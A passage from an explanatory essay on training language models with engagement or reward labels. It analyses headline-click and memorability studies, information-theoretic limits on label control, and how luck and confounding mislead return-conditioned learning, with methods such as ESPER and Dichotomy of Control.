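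One test used participants' actual recall, measuring perplexity (lower means more predictable text) on real advertisements they had remembered well or badly. Before training, the model's perplexity was 5.4 on the well-remembered advertisements and 5.1 on the badly remembered ones. After training on the study's well-remembered advertisements, it was 2.2 and 6.1. This suggests that memorable advertisements have recognisable patterns that a language model can learn. Some of those patterns may be brand names, however, and a writer can't change the client's brand to make an advertisement more memorable. SI and colleagues found that brands contribute heavily to memorability, and their generator did worse on brands it had not been trained on. They also give conflicting accounts of whether the version of Henry that scored the 5 million advertisements had been trained on the test advertisements.

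Twenty non-experts and three advertising professionals compared generated scripts with descriptions of the originals, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they found more effective. They preferred the generated script about 60% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-4's scripts. But they judged quality, and SI and colleagues note that people are poor at guessing what others will remember and that a true test would repeat the memory study with the generated advertisements, which they considered too expensive. The 44% is therefore an improvement in the memorability that Henry predicts, and nobody knows whether viewers would remember the new advertisements better.

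### Tests in 2025 and 2026

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained a language model with tokens for an engagement metric, published its output and counted readers' responses. Several studies did something similar to part of this.

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked much more capable models, including members of the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Llama families, for answers at different levels of engagement. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and sorted them into four levels by votes. To allow for differences in traffic, they compared each answer's votes only with those of other answers to the same question. They then asked each model to answer questions at each level, using only an instruction in the prompt and no training on votes.

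Another language model scored all the answers for logic, emotional appeal and expressiveness. The researchers trained a small predictor to infer the engagement level from these scores and tested whether a predictor trained on one set of answers worked on another.

| Predictor learned from | Tested on | Rank correlation with the level |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI answers | 0.95 |
| AI answers | Real answers | −0.07 |
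| Real answers | AI answers | 0.76 |

The models clearly varied their answers with the requested level of engagement, but a rule learned from those answers was useless for ranking real ones. When asked for more engagement, the models mainly added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the real sites, explicit logic had a weak negative association with votes, while emotional appeal and expressiveness had a positive one, a mismatch that Zhang and colleagues emphasise. However, a rule learned from real votes ranked the AI answers largely in the intended order (third row). The models therefore seem to have also changed some of the qualities associated with votes, but they changed the amount of logic so consistently that a rule trained on their answers relied on it.

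Adding a real answer from the requested level to the prompt helped a little. For the DeepSeek model, the correlation when applying the AI rule to real answers rose from −0.05 to 0.16. Examples of past successes therefore contain some information that an instruction lacks, and this is the main reason to expect a trained metric token to help. The researchers also asked 100 people which of two answers they would rather like or endorse. They preferred the AI answer to a matched real one in 60% of comparisons, even when the model was given no example and its answer was not revised. However, they were comparing answers side by side in a survey, not voting on a live site.

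Other recent studies train models on successful texts or use a model to measure success. For *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), researchers trained one model on the most-liked comments and another on randomly chosen comments. As with the advertisements, they selected successful texts for training instead of adding a control label. The predicted number of likes was 7.25 for comments from the first model and 2.20 for those from the second. *HotComment* (2026), a benchmark for writing popular comments, scores them with a trained popularity predictor and a simulated user. *From Latent Influence to Language* (2026) reports a test in which 50 Twitter users each compared about 100 pairs of generated posts, but these posts had no live audience either.

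Developers can test generated text on live users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports randomised trials in which some users of a chat model received an updated version and others the current one, and the developers compared how many people used each version and how much. These trials compare whole models and don't isolate the effect of a label. A trial of advertising text on Facebook counted real clicks, but its developers optimised the model for clicks instead of conditioning it on them. Jung and An propose using their model of headline clicks as the reward for a system that writes text, an idea they described in November 2026 as untested.

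## How much a text reveals about its effect, and what a label can gain

A plain engagement token gave little or no control in *CaM-Gen*. A short argument suggests that such tokens can never do much:

1. Training makes a model use a label only as far as the label helps it predict the words.
2. Outcomes such as clicks and likes depend only weakly on the words.
3. A label for such an outcome will therefore change the model's writing very little.

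The argument turns on how weak the link is, so it needs a way to measure the link and some data.

### Measuring the link between texts and labels

The formula from Castillo and colleagues gives the information that a label adds to the earlier text. With no earlier text, it gives the mutual information between texts and labels:

I(text; label) = H(label) − H(label | text) = H(text) − H(text | label),

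where H is again entropy. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The two expressions are equal, so a label tells a model exactly as much about the text as the text tells a reader about the label. This is why experiments on predicting clicks matter for a model that only writes.

Suppose that half of all texts have the label "high" and half have "low", and that an ideal reader can guess the label of any text with probability p. Then

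I = 1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p).

This gives about 0.03 bits for p = 0.6 and about 0.71 bits for p = 0.95. An accuracy of 60% is a fifth of the way from guessing to certainty, but it corresponds to only 3% of the information in the label.

The same accuracy implies more information if some texts are easier to judge than others. Suppose a reader can label one text in five with certainty and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the others. The reader is still right 60% of the time, but the mutual information is 0.2 bits, about seven times as much as if all the texts were equally easy to judge.

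Predictors also differ in how much of the information in a text they can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a version of mutual information that counts only the reduction in uncertainty that a limited set of predictors can achieve. An encrypted message, for example, contains all the information in the original, but someone without the key learns nothing from it. When a model predicts clicks badly, the text may contain little information about clicks, or the model may be unable to use the information that is there.

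### Why a small fall in loss can go with strong control

The information in a label is spread over the whole text. A model with a perplexity of 8 has an average loss of 3 bits per token, or 1,500 bits for a 500-token article. For that article, a label that supplies 0.03 bits lowers the average by 0.00006 bits per token, and one that supplies 0.71 bits lowers it by 0.0014, changes too small to notice on a graph of the training loss.

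But a label that lowers the loss only slightly can still give strong control. Suppose that half of the articles use the first person, and a label marks which ones do. The label supplies at most one bit, so it lowers the average loss by at most 0.002 bits per token. A model that has learned this label can still switch reliably between the two kinds of article. To judge control, we should compare the label's information with the most that such a label could supply (one bit here), not with the 1,500 bits in the article.

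A label therefore does have to help with prediction, but the training loss is a poor guide to how well the label will steer the model. In Higuchi and colleagues' artificial language, for example, training with labels lowered the average loss only when the researchers also supplied the label at test time.

Results from real text also show that a label's effect on loss can differ from its effect on control. Fan and colleagues used guidance to amplify 576 topic labels, which can supply at most log₂ 576, or 9.2 bits, per document. Over 1,000 tokens this is less than 0.01 bits per token, yet the labels clearly raised the grades of the guided text. On health prompts, an ordinary model given the same label and guidance did not improve (7.75 before and 7.66 after), so the benefit there came from training on the labels. URLs had lowered the training loss, but text guided by URLs scored about 0.4 points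 below text guided by topic labels on both health and history prompts.

The label most like a reward token in that study was an educational quality score, and the evidence for it is mixed. Adding "Quality Score: 5" left the grade on health prompts at 8.20, and guidance raised it to 8.69. On history prompts, the grade rose from 5.36 to 5.67 with the label and to 6.45 with guidance. But the ordinary model, which had never trained on these scores and could rely only on the usual meaning of "quality score", improved more on history, from 5.52 to 7.04. Guidance made the ordinary model slightly worse on health prompts, so only the health results suggest that training on the scores helped.

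If a label helps a model only very slightly, the model may never learn to use it during training. Researchers have measured models ignoring their labels.

### Accounts, subjects and wording

Large studies of social media support the claim that outcomes depend only weakly on words. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often people would retweet a link, using 852 million tweets from February 2015. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a prediction accounts for. R² is 0 for a prediction that always gives the average and 1 for a perfect one.

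Features of the content gave an R² close to zero, and adding how well the same link had done before left it below 0.05. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. The author's average number of past retweets raised it to 0.42, and the best model, on a subset of tweets with complete data, reached 0.48.

These figures are weaker evidence about the effect of wording than they seem. The content features were the website, the time of the tweet, a spam score, a subject category and a topic inferred from the page's title. None described the tweet's wording. The accounts also ranged from people with a handful of followers to the singer Katy Perry, who had 76 million. Any effect of wording would look small next to such differences. But a company that writes for its own account can't change its audience from one post to the next, so the useful figure for it is how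 much the content matters once the account is fixed.

Singh, Majumdar and Kumar (2026), in *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning*, provide figures for a rough estimate. They studied 32,456 Facebook posts by 162 furniture brands and combined reactions, comments and shares into one score. A model given only the brand reached an R² of 0.69, and one with 172 features of the posts and their timing reached 0.82. The gain of 0.13 is about 42% of the variation that brand identity left unexplained. But much of the gain may come from pictures. Text features made up 13% of the total importance in the model, compared with 32% for visual features and 51% for features based on the brand's posting history.

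Engagement with sponsored posts on Instagram also appears fairly predictable. Using only content, form and timing, the model in *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram* (2026) reached an R² of 0.40 for likes and 0.49 for comments. Among individuals, it did worst on the biggest celebrities. Some of its accuracy could still come from differences between accounts, since a post's style may reveal what kind of account made it.

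A better test of wording compares posts by the same author about the same thing. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, collected pairs of tweets in which a user posted the same link with different text. They kept pairs posted within 12 hours of each other by users with more than 5,000 followers, and dropped the half whose texts were most alike. From the rest they took the pairs with the largest differences in retweets, 5% at each end. People picked the more successful tweet 61.3% of the time on average, and the majority choice of 39 people was right for 73% of pairs. A classifier that used word counts and features such as length and requests to share chose correctly for 65.6% of new pairs.

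So wording does matter, though its effect was hard to predict even in pairs with large differences. The classifier was simple by later standards and was trained on only 11,404 pairs. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a language model with 13 billion parameters trained on like counts chose the more successful of two tweets 76% to 78% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 55% to 56% of the time, even with ten solved examples in the prompt. The two tweets came from the same brand but didn't have to share a link, so they could differ in subject, and the trained model could use that as well as the wording.

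The same model sorted single tweets into low, medium and high likes with 58% to 62% accuracy. The paper compares this with 33% for random guessing. But the medium class covers the 30th to 80th percentile, so always answering "medium" would score 50% if the test tweets follow those proportions.

### Clicks on headlines

Randomised tests remove most of these complications. From 2013 to 2015 the news site Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to random groups of visitors and recorded how many people saw and clicked each one. Researchers later published the results as the Upworthy Research Archive.

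In *LOLA*, Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) ran two surveys in which 541 students chose the more attractive headline from pairs whose click rates differed significantly. The students chose the headline with the higher click rate 45.2% and 51.6% of the time, neither significantly different from chance. When language models had to pick the best headline in each test, GPT-4 succeeded in 38% to 40% of tests, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on click rates succeeded in 46.9%. Ye and colleagues concluded that such models cannot replace experiments. They put random guessing at 33%, but the number of headlines per test in their data implies about 25%, which would make the trained model's lead over chance larger.

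In November 2026, Jung and An used the same archive to study the simpler question of which of two headlines got the higher click rate. From each test, they took the pair with the clearest statistically significant difference. Both headlines in a pair introduced the same article, with the same picture and opening paragraph. They used tests from before October 2014 for training and 2,892 pairs from later tests for evaluation.

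The main model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers first showed it each pair of headlines and asked which it would click on. They then trained a small set of added weights on the click records. For each article, the model saw up to eight headlines marked with letters and learned to give each letter a probability matching its headline's share of the summed click rates. For example, if two headlines have click rates of 1.20% and 0.27%, the target probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18.

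| Predictor | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click on | 53.7% |
| Classifier using words and word pairs, trained on clicks | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with ten similar solved pairs in the prompt | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Classifier using sentence embeddings, trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
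| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

By the formula above, an accuracy of 53.7% implies at least 0.004 bits of information about the winner, and 86.5% implies at least 0.43 bits. The headlines were the same, so the model couldn't use most of the information in them before training. More reasoning and a majority vote of five answers didn't close the gap, with Opus 5.5 reaching 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs. A second way of training Qwen3-8B, which used the numbers of views and clicks directly, scored 87.4%, not significantly better than 86.5%.

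One thing the untrained model got wrong was the effect of question marks. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose (the correlation between having one and winning was −0.17), but Qwen3-8B tended to pick them when asked to choose as a reader (+0.08). Opus 5.5 leaned against them, but less than half as strongly as readers had (−0.07). After training on clicks, an 8B model asked the same question came close to the true figure (−0.17).

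Memory of the published archive probably doesn't explain the result. Jung and An gave the untrained model the first half of 600 headlines, and it completed only one exactly. It didn't recall winners more often than losers. The amount of training data mattered more, with accuracy rising from 77.8% with a quarter of the training tests to 84.5% with half.

The pairs were easier than a typical choice, because the researchers had selected them for clear differences. A third of the later tests had no qualifying pair. When the same trained 8B model had to pick the best of all the headlines in a test, about four on average, it succeeded 46.1% of the time, compared with 25.1% for guessing. This is close to the 46.9% that Ye and colleagues reported, so the two studies disagree much less than they appear to from their main figures.

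Clicks are also easier to predict when the outcome covers more people. Compared with assuming the same click rate for every headline on an article, the model trained on views and clicks improved the prediction of whether one visitor would click by only 0.0002 bits. At a typical click rate of 1%, the uncertainty about one visitor's click is about 0.08 bits, so the wording removes roughly 0.2% of it. Headlines in the archive had thousands of views on average, and over that many people small differences in the chance of a click show up fairly reliably in the click rates. A label that records which headline won a large test is therefore far easier to predict from the text than one that records a single visitor's click.

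The claim that outcomes depend only weakly on words is too strong for headline clicks. Jung and An's study shows that headlines contain usable information about clicks. But it tested only prediction, so it doesn't show that a model conditioned on clicks would write more successful headlines.

### Watch time, news and likes

Jung and An repeated the comparison for three other kinds of behaviour. The table shows results when the models had no information about the viewer or reader. Opus 5.5 answered the headline questions and Sonnet 5.5 the others.

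| Outcome | Task | Chance | Prompted model | 8B model trained on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline clicks | Pick the winner of two headlines | 50% | 72.1% | 86.5% |
| Likes per view | Say whether a short video is in the top or bottom quarter | 50% | 60.6% | 71.8% |
| Watch time | Pick the video that one viewer watched for longer | 50% | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| News clicks | Pick the headline that one reader clicked, from up to five | 22.1% | 28.7% | 31.0% |

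The watch-time test used pairs of videos of similar length that the Chinese app Kuaishou had inserted at random into the same person's feed on the same day. The viewer had watched exactly one of the two to the end or for more than about 18 seconds. The models saw only the captions. On the full set of 3,000 pairs, the trained model picked the right video 56.2% of the time, which implies that the captions carry at least 0.01 bits of information about which video it was.

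Captions leave out almost everything in a video, but this can't be the whole explanation. A predictor that used the share of earlier viewers who had watched each video for a long time scored only 53.6%, so even other people's responses were a weak guide to a particular viewer's. Adding the viewer's recent history raised Sonnet's score from 53.5% to 59.4%. For news, adding the reader's last ten clicked headlines raised the trained model's score from 28.9% to 38.2% on 20,000 lists of articles.

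The two outcomes that were hard to predict each concern one person's choice, while headline clicks and likes per view are averages over many people. So the comparison can't show that watch time itself is harder to predict from text than clicks. A video's average watch time might be more predictable than one viewer's, just as a headline's click rate is more predictable than one visitor's click.

The result for likes also needs caution, because the test left out the middle half of the videos, which made the groups easier to tell apart, and a simple model that used only video length scored 68.6%. On a separate set of videos matched for length, the simple model fell to chance and the trained model still beat it by 15 points, so the title and category do contain information beyond length. Adding written descriptions of four frames raised the trained model's score from 71.8% to 79.1%, so much of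 what makes people like a video is evidently in the pictures, which a title writer can't change.

### What perfect conditioning can gain

When the link between words and outcome is weak, a label has little effect even if the model has learned it perfectly. Suppose, for example, that a model writes two types of text, A and B, equally often. Type A gets the label "high" with probability p and type B with probability 1 − p, where p is above one half. Without a label, half of the model's texts do well. If the model always wrote type A, the share would be p.

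By Bayes' rule, a model conditioned on "high" writes type A with probability p and type B with probability 1 − p. Its success rate is therefore

p² + (1 − p)².

For p = 0.6, the success rate is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. Always writing type A would give 60%, so conditioning gains 2 of the 10 available percentage points. For p = 0.95, the success rate is 90.5%, a gain of 40.5 of the 45 available points. In general, conditioning achieves a share of 2p − 1 of the possible gain, which is 20% in the first case and 90% in the second.

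This is because conditioning reproduces the types of successful text in the proportions in which they occur. If p is 0.6, 40% of the successful texts are of type B, and so are 40% of the texts a perfect model generates.

The same calculation works for any collection of texts. If the unlabelled model's texts succeed with an average probability of p(c), the success rate after conditioning is

p(c) + [the variance of p(c | x) across texts] / p(c).

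For a yes-or-no outcome, perfect conditioning raises the success rate by R² × (1 − p(c)), where R² is the share of the outcome's variation explained by the best possible prediction from the text. If R² is 0.05 and the label is balanced, the success rate rises from 50% to 52.5%. If R² is 0.40, it rises to 70%. The studies of Twitter, Facebook and Instagram measured R² for counts and scores rather than yes-or-no outcomes, and most of them used more than the text, so their figures are only a rough guide to the possible gain from a high-or-low label.

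Rarer labels can give larger relative gains. If "high" means the top tenth of texts and R² is again 0.05, conditioning raises the success rate from 10% to 14.5%. But a rare label may be harder to predict from the text, which would lower R².

Guidance changes the result for types A and B. With a weight of γ, the probability of type A becomes

p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

For p = 0.6 and a weight of 5, this is 0.88. The success rate rises to 57.7%, about 77% of the possible gain.

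| Chance that type A does well | Information in the label | Success with plain conditioning | Success with a guidance weight of 5 | Success if always writing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.007 bits | 50.5% | 52.3% | 55% |
| 0.60 | 0.03 bits | 52.0% | 57.7% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.19 bits | 62.5% | 74.8% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 0.71 bits | 90.5% | 95.0% | 95% |

Weak information therefore limits plain conditioning much more than it limits guidance. But even perfect guidance can't gain much if type A's advantage is small. If type A succeeds only 60% of the time, no guidance weight can raise the success rate above 60%.

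If p were 0.865, the accuracy of Jung and An's trained model, plain conditioning would capture 73% of the possible gain. A token for "won the test" would probably capture less, because their model compared two headlines with a clear difference, while a model that learns from a token is trained on one headline at a time, without the one it competed against.

The example also assumes that the model has learned the right probabilities. Guidance can make up for a label that the model has only partly learned. Suppose that the true value of p is 0.6 but the model writes type A with probability 0.55 when conditioned on "high". Its success rate is 51%, and a guidance weight of 5 raises it to 54.6%. If the model has instead learned a slight preference for type B, guidance magnifies that mistake, as it did with the click discriminator's errors.

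## Luck and confounding in outcome labels

In the calculations above, perfect conditioning could be nearly useless but never harmful. This result assumes that the label records exactly what the developer wants more of, and that a text is as likely to succeed for a new writer as it was in the records. Engagement data often violate both assumptions. A label that means "this did well" selects everything that accompanied success, including good luck and circumstances a writer can't choose, such as a famous name on the account. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, and researchers in that field have worked out when such labels mislead.

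### Return-conditioned supervised learning

Return-conditioned supervised learning trains an agent on records of past behaviour, together with how each one turned out. A record, or trajectory, lists the situations (states) that an agent met, the action it took in each and the reward that followed. The sum of the rewards is the return. For a state s, an action a and a return g, the training loss at each step is

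loss = −log p(a | s, g).

This is imitation with a reward token. The user supplies a high return, and the agent does what past agents typically did when they obtained it. The best-known version, the decision transformer of 2021, feeds a GPT-2-type network an alternating sequence of returns, states and actions (*Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, 2026). The return at each step covers only the rewards still to come, so the program lowers the target whenever the agent receives a reward. The type of network seems to matter little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a far smaller network, given only the current state and the target return, did as well on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks.

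Language models fit the same description. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A model with a control token for high engagement is then a return-conditioned agent whose only reward arrives after the last word. If it has learned its training data perfectly, it chooses action a with probability

p(a | s, g) = p(a | s) · [p(g | s, a) / p(g | s)],

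which is the rearranged Bayes' rule again. The bracket is large for actions that often led to the return g. It takes no account of what happened the rest of the time.

### A gamble and a safe choice

Suppose a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while a safe choice always pays 2. The gamble is worth 1 on average. If past agents chose each option half the time, they earned 1.5 on average. Every record with a return of 10 comes from the gamble, so an agent conditioned on 10 always gambles and earns 1 on average, less than the agents it learned from. More data won't help, because the records are already accurate. The gamblers who lost are labeled with a return of 0, so they don't affect what the agent does when asked for 10.

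Asking for 2 would fix this example, but the developer would have to know in advance what reward a good choice reliably gives. In other cases no target works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between two options that each give a reward of either 0 or 1. Suppose the good option has a 90% chance of giving 1, but past agents chose it only 10% of the time. The bad option has a 10% chance of giving 1, and they chose it the other 90% of the time. Each option then produced half of the past successes, so an agent conditioned on success picks each one half the time. It gets a reward of 1 in 50% of cases, compared with 18% for the past agents and 90% for an agent that always picks the good option.

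Conditioning at least helped in that case. Russo proves more generally that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate when success is a yes-or-no event and the label records that event. For a single choice, his formula for the gain matches the one for whole texts in the previous section.

This guarantee doesn't cover the gamble because the developer wants a high average, not a return of 10. Russo gives a rule that turns payoffs into yes-or-no labels without changing the goal. The rule scales each payoff to between 0 and 1 and marks the record as a success with that probability. A payoff of 10 always counts as a success, a payoff of 2 counts one time in five, and a payoff of 0 never counts. The gamble now succeeds 10% of the time and the safe choice 20%. An agent conditioned on success makes the safe choice two times in three and earns 1.67 on average, a little more than the past agents.

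Engagement labels usually mark everything above some cut-off, and their effect depends on how high the cut-off is. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. Ninety-nine gave an average reward of 0.5, with most results near 0 or 1, and one reliably gave about 0.9. A moderately high cut-off picked out the reliable option better than the proportional rule did. A very high cut-off favoured the erratic options because they exceeded it more often, and the average reward fell below its starting level.

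*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that conditioning on a high return favours actions with a good upper tail over actions with a good average. Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal. It may suit a publisher that needs one viral hit and doesn't mind a hundred failures, but it doesn't suit one that depends on steady traffic.

Luck affects a headline's click rate more when fewer people see it. Among headlines with a long-run click rate of 1%, about 40% will have a recorded rate of 2% or more after 50 views, because one click is enough. After 5,000 views, almost none will. A label for rates of 2% or more will therefore pick out many headlines that hardly anyone saw, and the model will learn to associate the label with whatever subjects those headlines share.

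### When conditioning on the return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions:

1. **Near-determinism.** The same action in the same state leads to the same reward and the same next state, except with a probability of at most ε.
2. **Coverage.** From every starting state, the records contain the requested return with a probability of at least α.
3. **Consistency.** The target falls by the amount of each reward that the agent receives.

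If a task has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the agent's average return then falls short of the requested one by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

When nothing is random, ε is zero and a perfectly trained agent achieves the outcome someone asks for, as long as the records contain it. In the gamble, with payoffs scaled so that 10 becomes 1, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1. The bound on the shortfall is then 2.2, which is uninformative because the shortfall can't exceed 1. A small ε doesn't guarantee a small shortfall if the target is rare. In another of the paper's examples, ε is 0.01, the safe option yields 0.99, and the gamble yields 1 one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. An agent conditioned on 1 still picks the gamble every time.

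The theorem helps explain why reward tokens worked so well for toxicity. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, and a frozen classifier always gives that text the same score, so ε is zero. With clicks, the text is just as predictable, but the same finished text can get different rewards.

Another obstacle is that a return describes a whole trajectory, so the agent can't easily join the good beginning of one record to the good ending of another, a skill known as stitching. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that drops the third condition and sets the target at every step to the best return that any record achieved from the current state. In a maze where some records led from the left to the goal, while others started at the bottom and never reached it, the method could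 combine the two and get from the bottom to the goal. On nine simulated running and hopping tasks, its scores totaled 602, compared with 524 for the best of three fixed targets.

The remedy does not correct for luck. In the gamble example, the best recorded return is 10, so the method would also select the gamble. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind can fail in random environments and say that finding a theoretical solution is an open problem.

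### Labels based on the expected outcome

One way to remove luck is to label each record with the average result of behaving that way. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a method called ESPER around this idea:

1. A neural network sorts the trajectories into groups. It learns to make the groups informative about what the agent did, but useless for predicting how chance events turned out. A second network tries to make such predictions from the groups, and the first learns to defeat it.
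2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The agent trains as before, with the group's average in place of the actual return.

In the gambling example, every gamble gets the label 1, whether it won or lost, and every safe choice gets the label 2. Asking for the highest label therefore produces the safe choice.

| Label, and what the developer asks for | Probability of the safe choice | Average payoff |
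|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | 1.50 |
| Actual payoff, asking for 10 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Success in proportion to the payoff, asking for success | 67% | 1.67 |
| Average payoff of the chosen option, asking for 2 | 100% | 2.00 |

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three games in which the highest possible average return is 1. In the simplest, one action always returns 1 and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. It produced a third of the records with a return of 1, so an agent that learned the data perfectly and was conditioned on 1 would choose it a third of the time and average −0.17. In the experiment, the ordinary return-conditioned agent averaged −0.02 at best, and ESPER reached 1.

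The second game was a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The ordinary agent reached 0.57 and ESPER 0.81, while a conventional method that estimates the value of each action reached 0.70. As the theory predicts, the ordinary agent didn't improve when its data increased from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps. In the third game, Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes avoided the rightmost column, ESPER reached 0.99. The size of its improvement over the ordinary agent is unclear, because the paper reports 0.8 for that agent in one place and no more than 0.2 in another.

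A publisher could also train a predictor on past outcomes and label each text with the predicted outcome. SI and colleagues used predictions this way when they selected advertisements by Henry's memorability scores. A good predictor draws on many similar texts, so a post no longer gets a top label just because it was lucky. But the labels are only as good as the predictor, which also learns any misleading patterns in the records.

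### Large and small accounts

Averaging can't remove a confounder, a third factor that affects both the text and the outcome. Consider a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 posts from large accounts and 1,000 from small ones, in which formality has no effect on the score. Posts from large accounts score high 80% of the time and are formal 90% of the time, compared with 20% and 10% for posts from small accounts.

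| Account and style | Posts | High-scoring posts |
|---|---|---|
| Large, formal | 900 | 720 |
| Large, informal | 100 | 80 |
| Small, formal | 100 | 20 |
| Small, informal | 900 | 180 |

Half of all posts are formal, compared with 740 of the 1,000 high-scoring posts. A model that learns these records perfectly will write formally 74% of the time when conditioned on a high score. A small account that uses the model will sound more like a large one, but it will still score high 20% of the time.

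The problem can't be detected from the text and scores alone. Formal posts succeed 74% of the time and informal ones 26%, so the formula for perfect conditioning predicts that the success rate will rise from 50% to 61.5%, but the real gain is zero. Russo suggests that developers can estimate the benefit of conditioning without new trials by measuring how much it changes the model's choices. Here that check would also predict a substantial benefit. His proof doesn't cover this example because it assumes that the outcome depends only on the recorded state and the actions, whereas here it depends on the account, which isn't recorded.

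Conditioning on high scores can even make a model favor a style that lowers them. If formality cut the chance of a high score by ten percentage points, from 85% to 75% for large accounts and from 25% to 15% for small ones, 69% of the high-scoring posts would still be formal.

Labels based on expected outcomes make the error worse. A predictor given only the text will score formal posts 0.74 and informal posts 0.26. A model conditioned on the higher score will write formally every time, compared with 74% of the time under the raw label.

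*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) describes a case where developers use readers' responses to train a model to stop producing hate speech. If some hateful texts received good responses for unrelated reasons, the model may still produce some hate speech after training.

The obvious fix is to include account size in the prompt. Among large accounts, 90% of successful posts and 90% of unsuccessful posts are formal, so a high score no longer predicts style, and the token correctly has no effect. Khandelwal and colleagues already named the account in their prompts.

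But this works only for factors that someone recorded. A site may record how many followers an account has but not whether an editor promoted a post by hand. CaM-Gen's causal features have the same weakness.

### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, turn the distinction between choice and circumstance into a constraint on the label. Their example is a more extreme gamble, in which one action leads to 100 with a probability of 0.01 and another always pays 10. Instead of the return, they use a learned label z, which summarises the agent's future behaviour. Training allows only labels for which

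I(reward; z | history, action) = 0,

and imposes the same rule on the next state. In words, once we know what the agent did, the label must not reveal anything more about how the world responded. A label for "won 100" breaks the rule, because it reveals that the gamble paid off. A label for "gambled" does not.

A separate network estimates the average return for each value of z. To act, the program draws many values and conditions the agent on the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent's average return then equals that estimate, provided that training succeeds perfectly and the environment behaves as it did in the records.

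On the problem with a rarely chosen good option, ordinary return conditioning with 1,000 records picked the two options equally often, while the new method came close to the best possible result. In another test, an agent had to cross a frozen lake on which it often slipped sideways. When 30% of the actions in the records were random, the decision transformer did about as well as the new method. At 70%, the decision transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while the new method still performed reasonably well.

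For a finished text, the constraint becomes I(response; z | text) = 0, so the label z can depend on the readers' response only through the text. A label for "many upvotes" violates this constraint, because it can differ between two identical posts. A label that satisfies it and has no randomness of its own is a property of the text, that is, an attribute. The engagement data then serve only to estimate which attribute goes with the best average response.

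The constraint removes luck from the label, but confounding can still make the estimated success rate wrong. In the account example, "formal" is an acceptable label, and formal posts have an estimated success rate of 74%. A small account won't get that rate, because the guarantee holds only if the records match the conditions in which the model will write.

### Randomised comparisons

Random assignment removes a confounder even if nobody has thought of it. If a coin toss decided the style of every post in the example, large accounts would have 400 high-scoring formal posts and 400 high-scoring informal ones, and small accounts would have 100 of each. Half of the successes would be formal, the same share as in the whole collection. Confounding can also affect chatbots that learn from users' preferences, because people who type different kinds of prompts may also judge the answers by different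 standards. In the case study in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), fully randomising the prompt type eliminates this confounding.

Headline tests such as Upworthy's come close to this ideal, because the audience, the subject and the picture can't explain a consistent difference in click rates. Pairs of Facebook advertisements that differ only in their text also hold the picture fixed.

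Randomised headline tests can still produce misleading labels. In a small test, a headline can win by chance. A randomised test also measures the effect of the whole headline, whose features the editor chose together. If editors who put a number in a headline also tend to choose livelier verbs, a model may learn to add numbers when the verbs caused the wins. Finally, a label for "won the test" depends on the competition. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that a high return in a game may only mean that the opponent was weak. Similarly, a mediocre headline can win against a poor one.

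### A robot that conditions on advantage

Instead of randomising the circumstances, a developer can subtract their effect. The advantage of an action is how much better it is expected to turn out than the usual action in the same situation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence used advantages to train *π*0.6*, a robot model that makes espresso, folds laundry and assembles boxes. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and the robot loses one point for every time step and many points for a failure.

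From these records, a second network learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction. For a successful attempt, this amounts to predicting how many steps remain. The advantage of an action is then

(rewards over the next N steps) + (predicted return after them) − (predicted return before them).

If the network predicts that a crumpled shirt will take another 100 steps, and 20 steps later predicts another 70, the advantage is −20 − 70 + 100, or +10. The robot is 10 steps ahead of the prediction. A label based on total time would favour attempts that began with a flat shirt, whatever the robot did. Luck later in the attempt doesn't affect the advantage label, because the label uses the predicted return for everything after the N steps.

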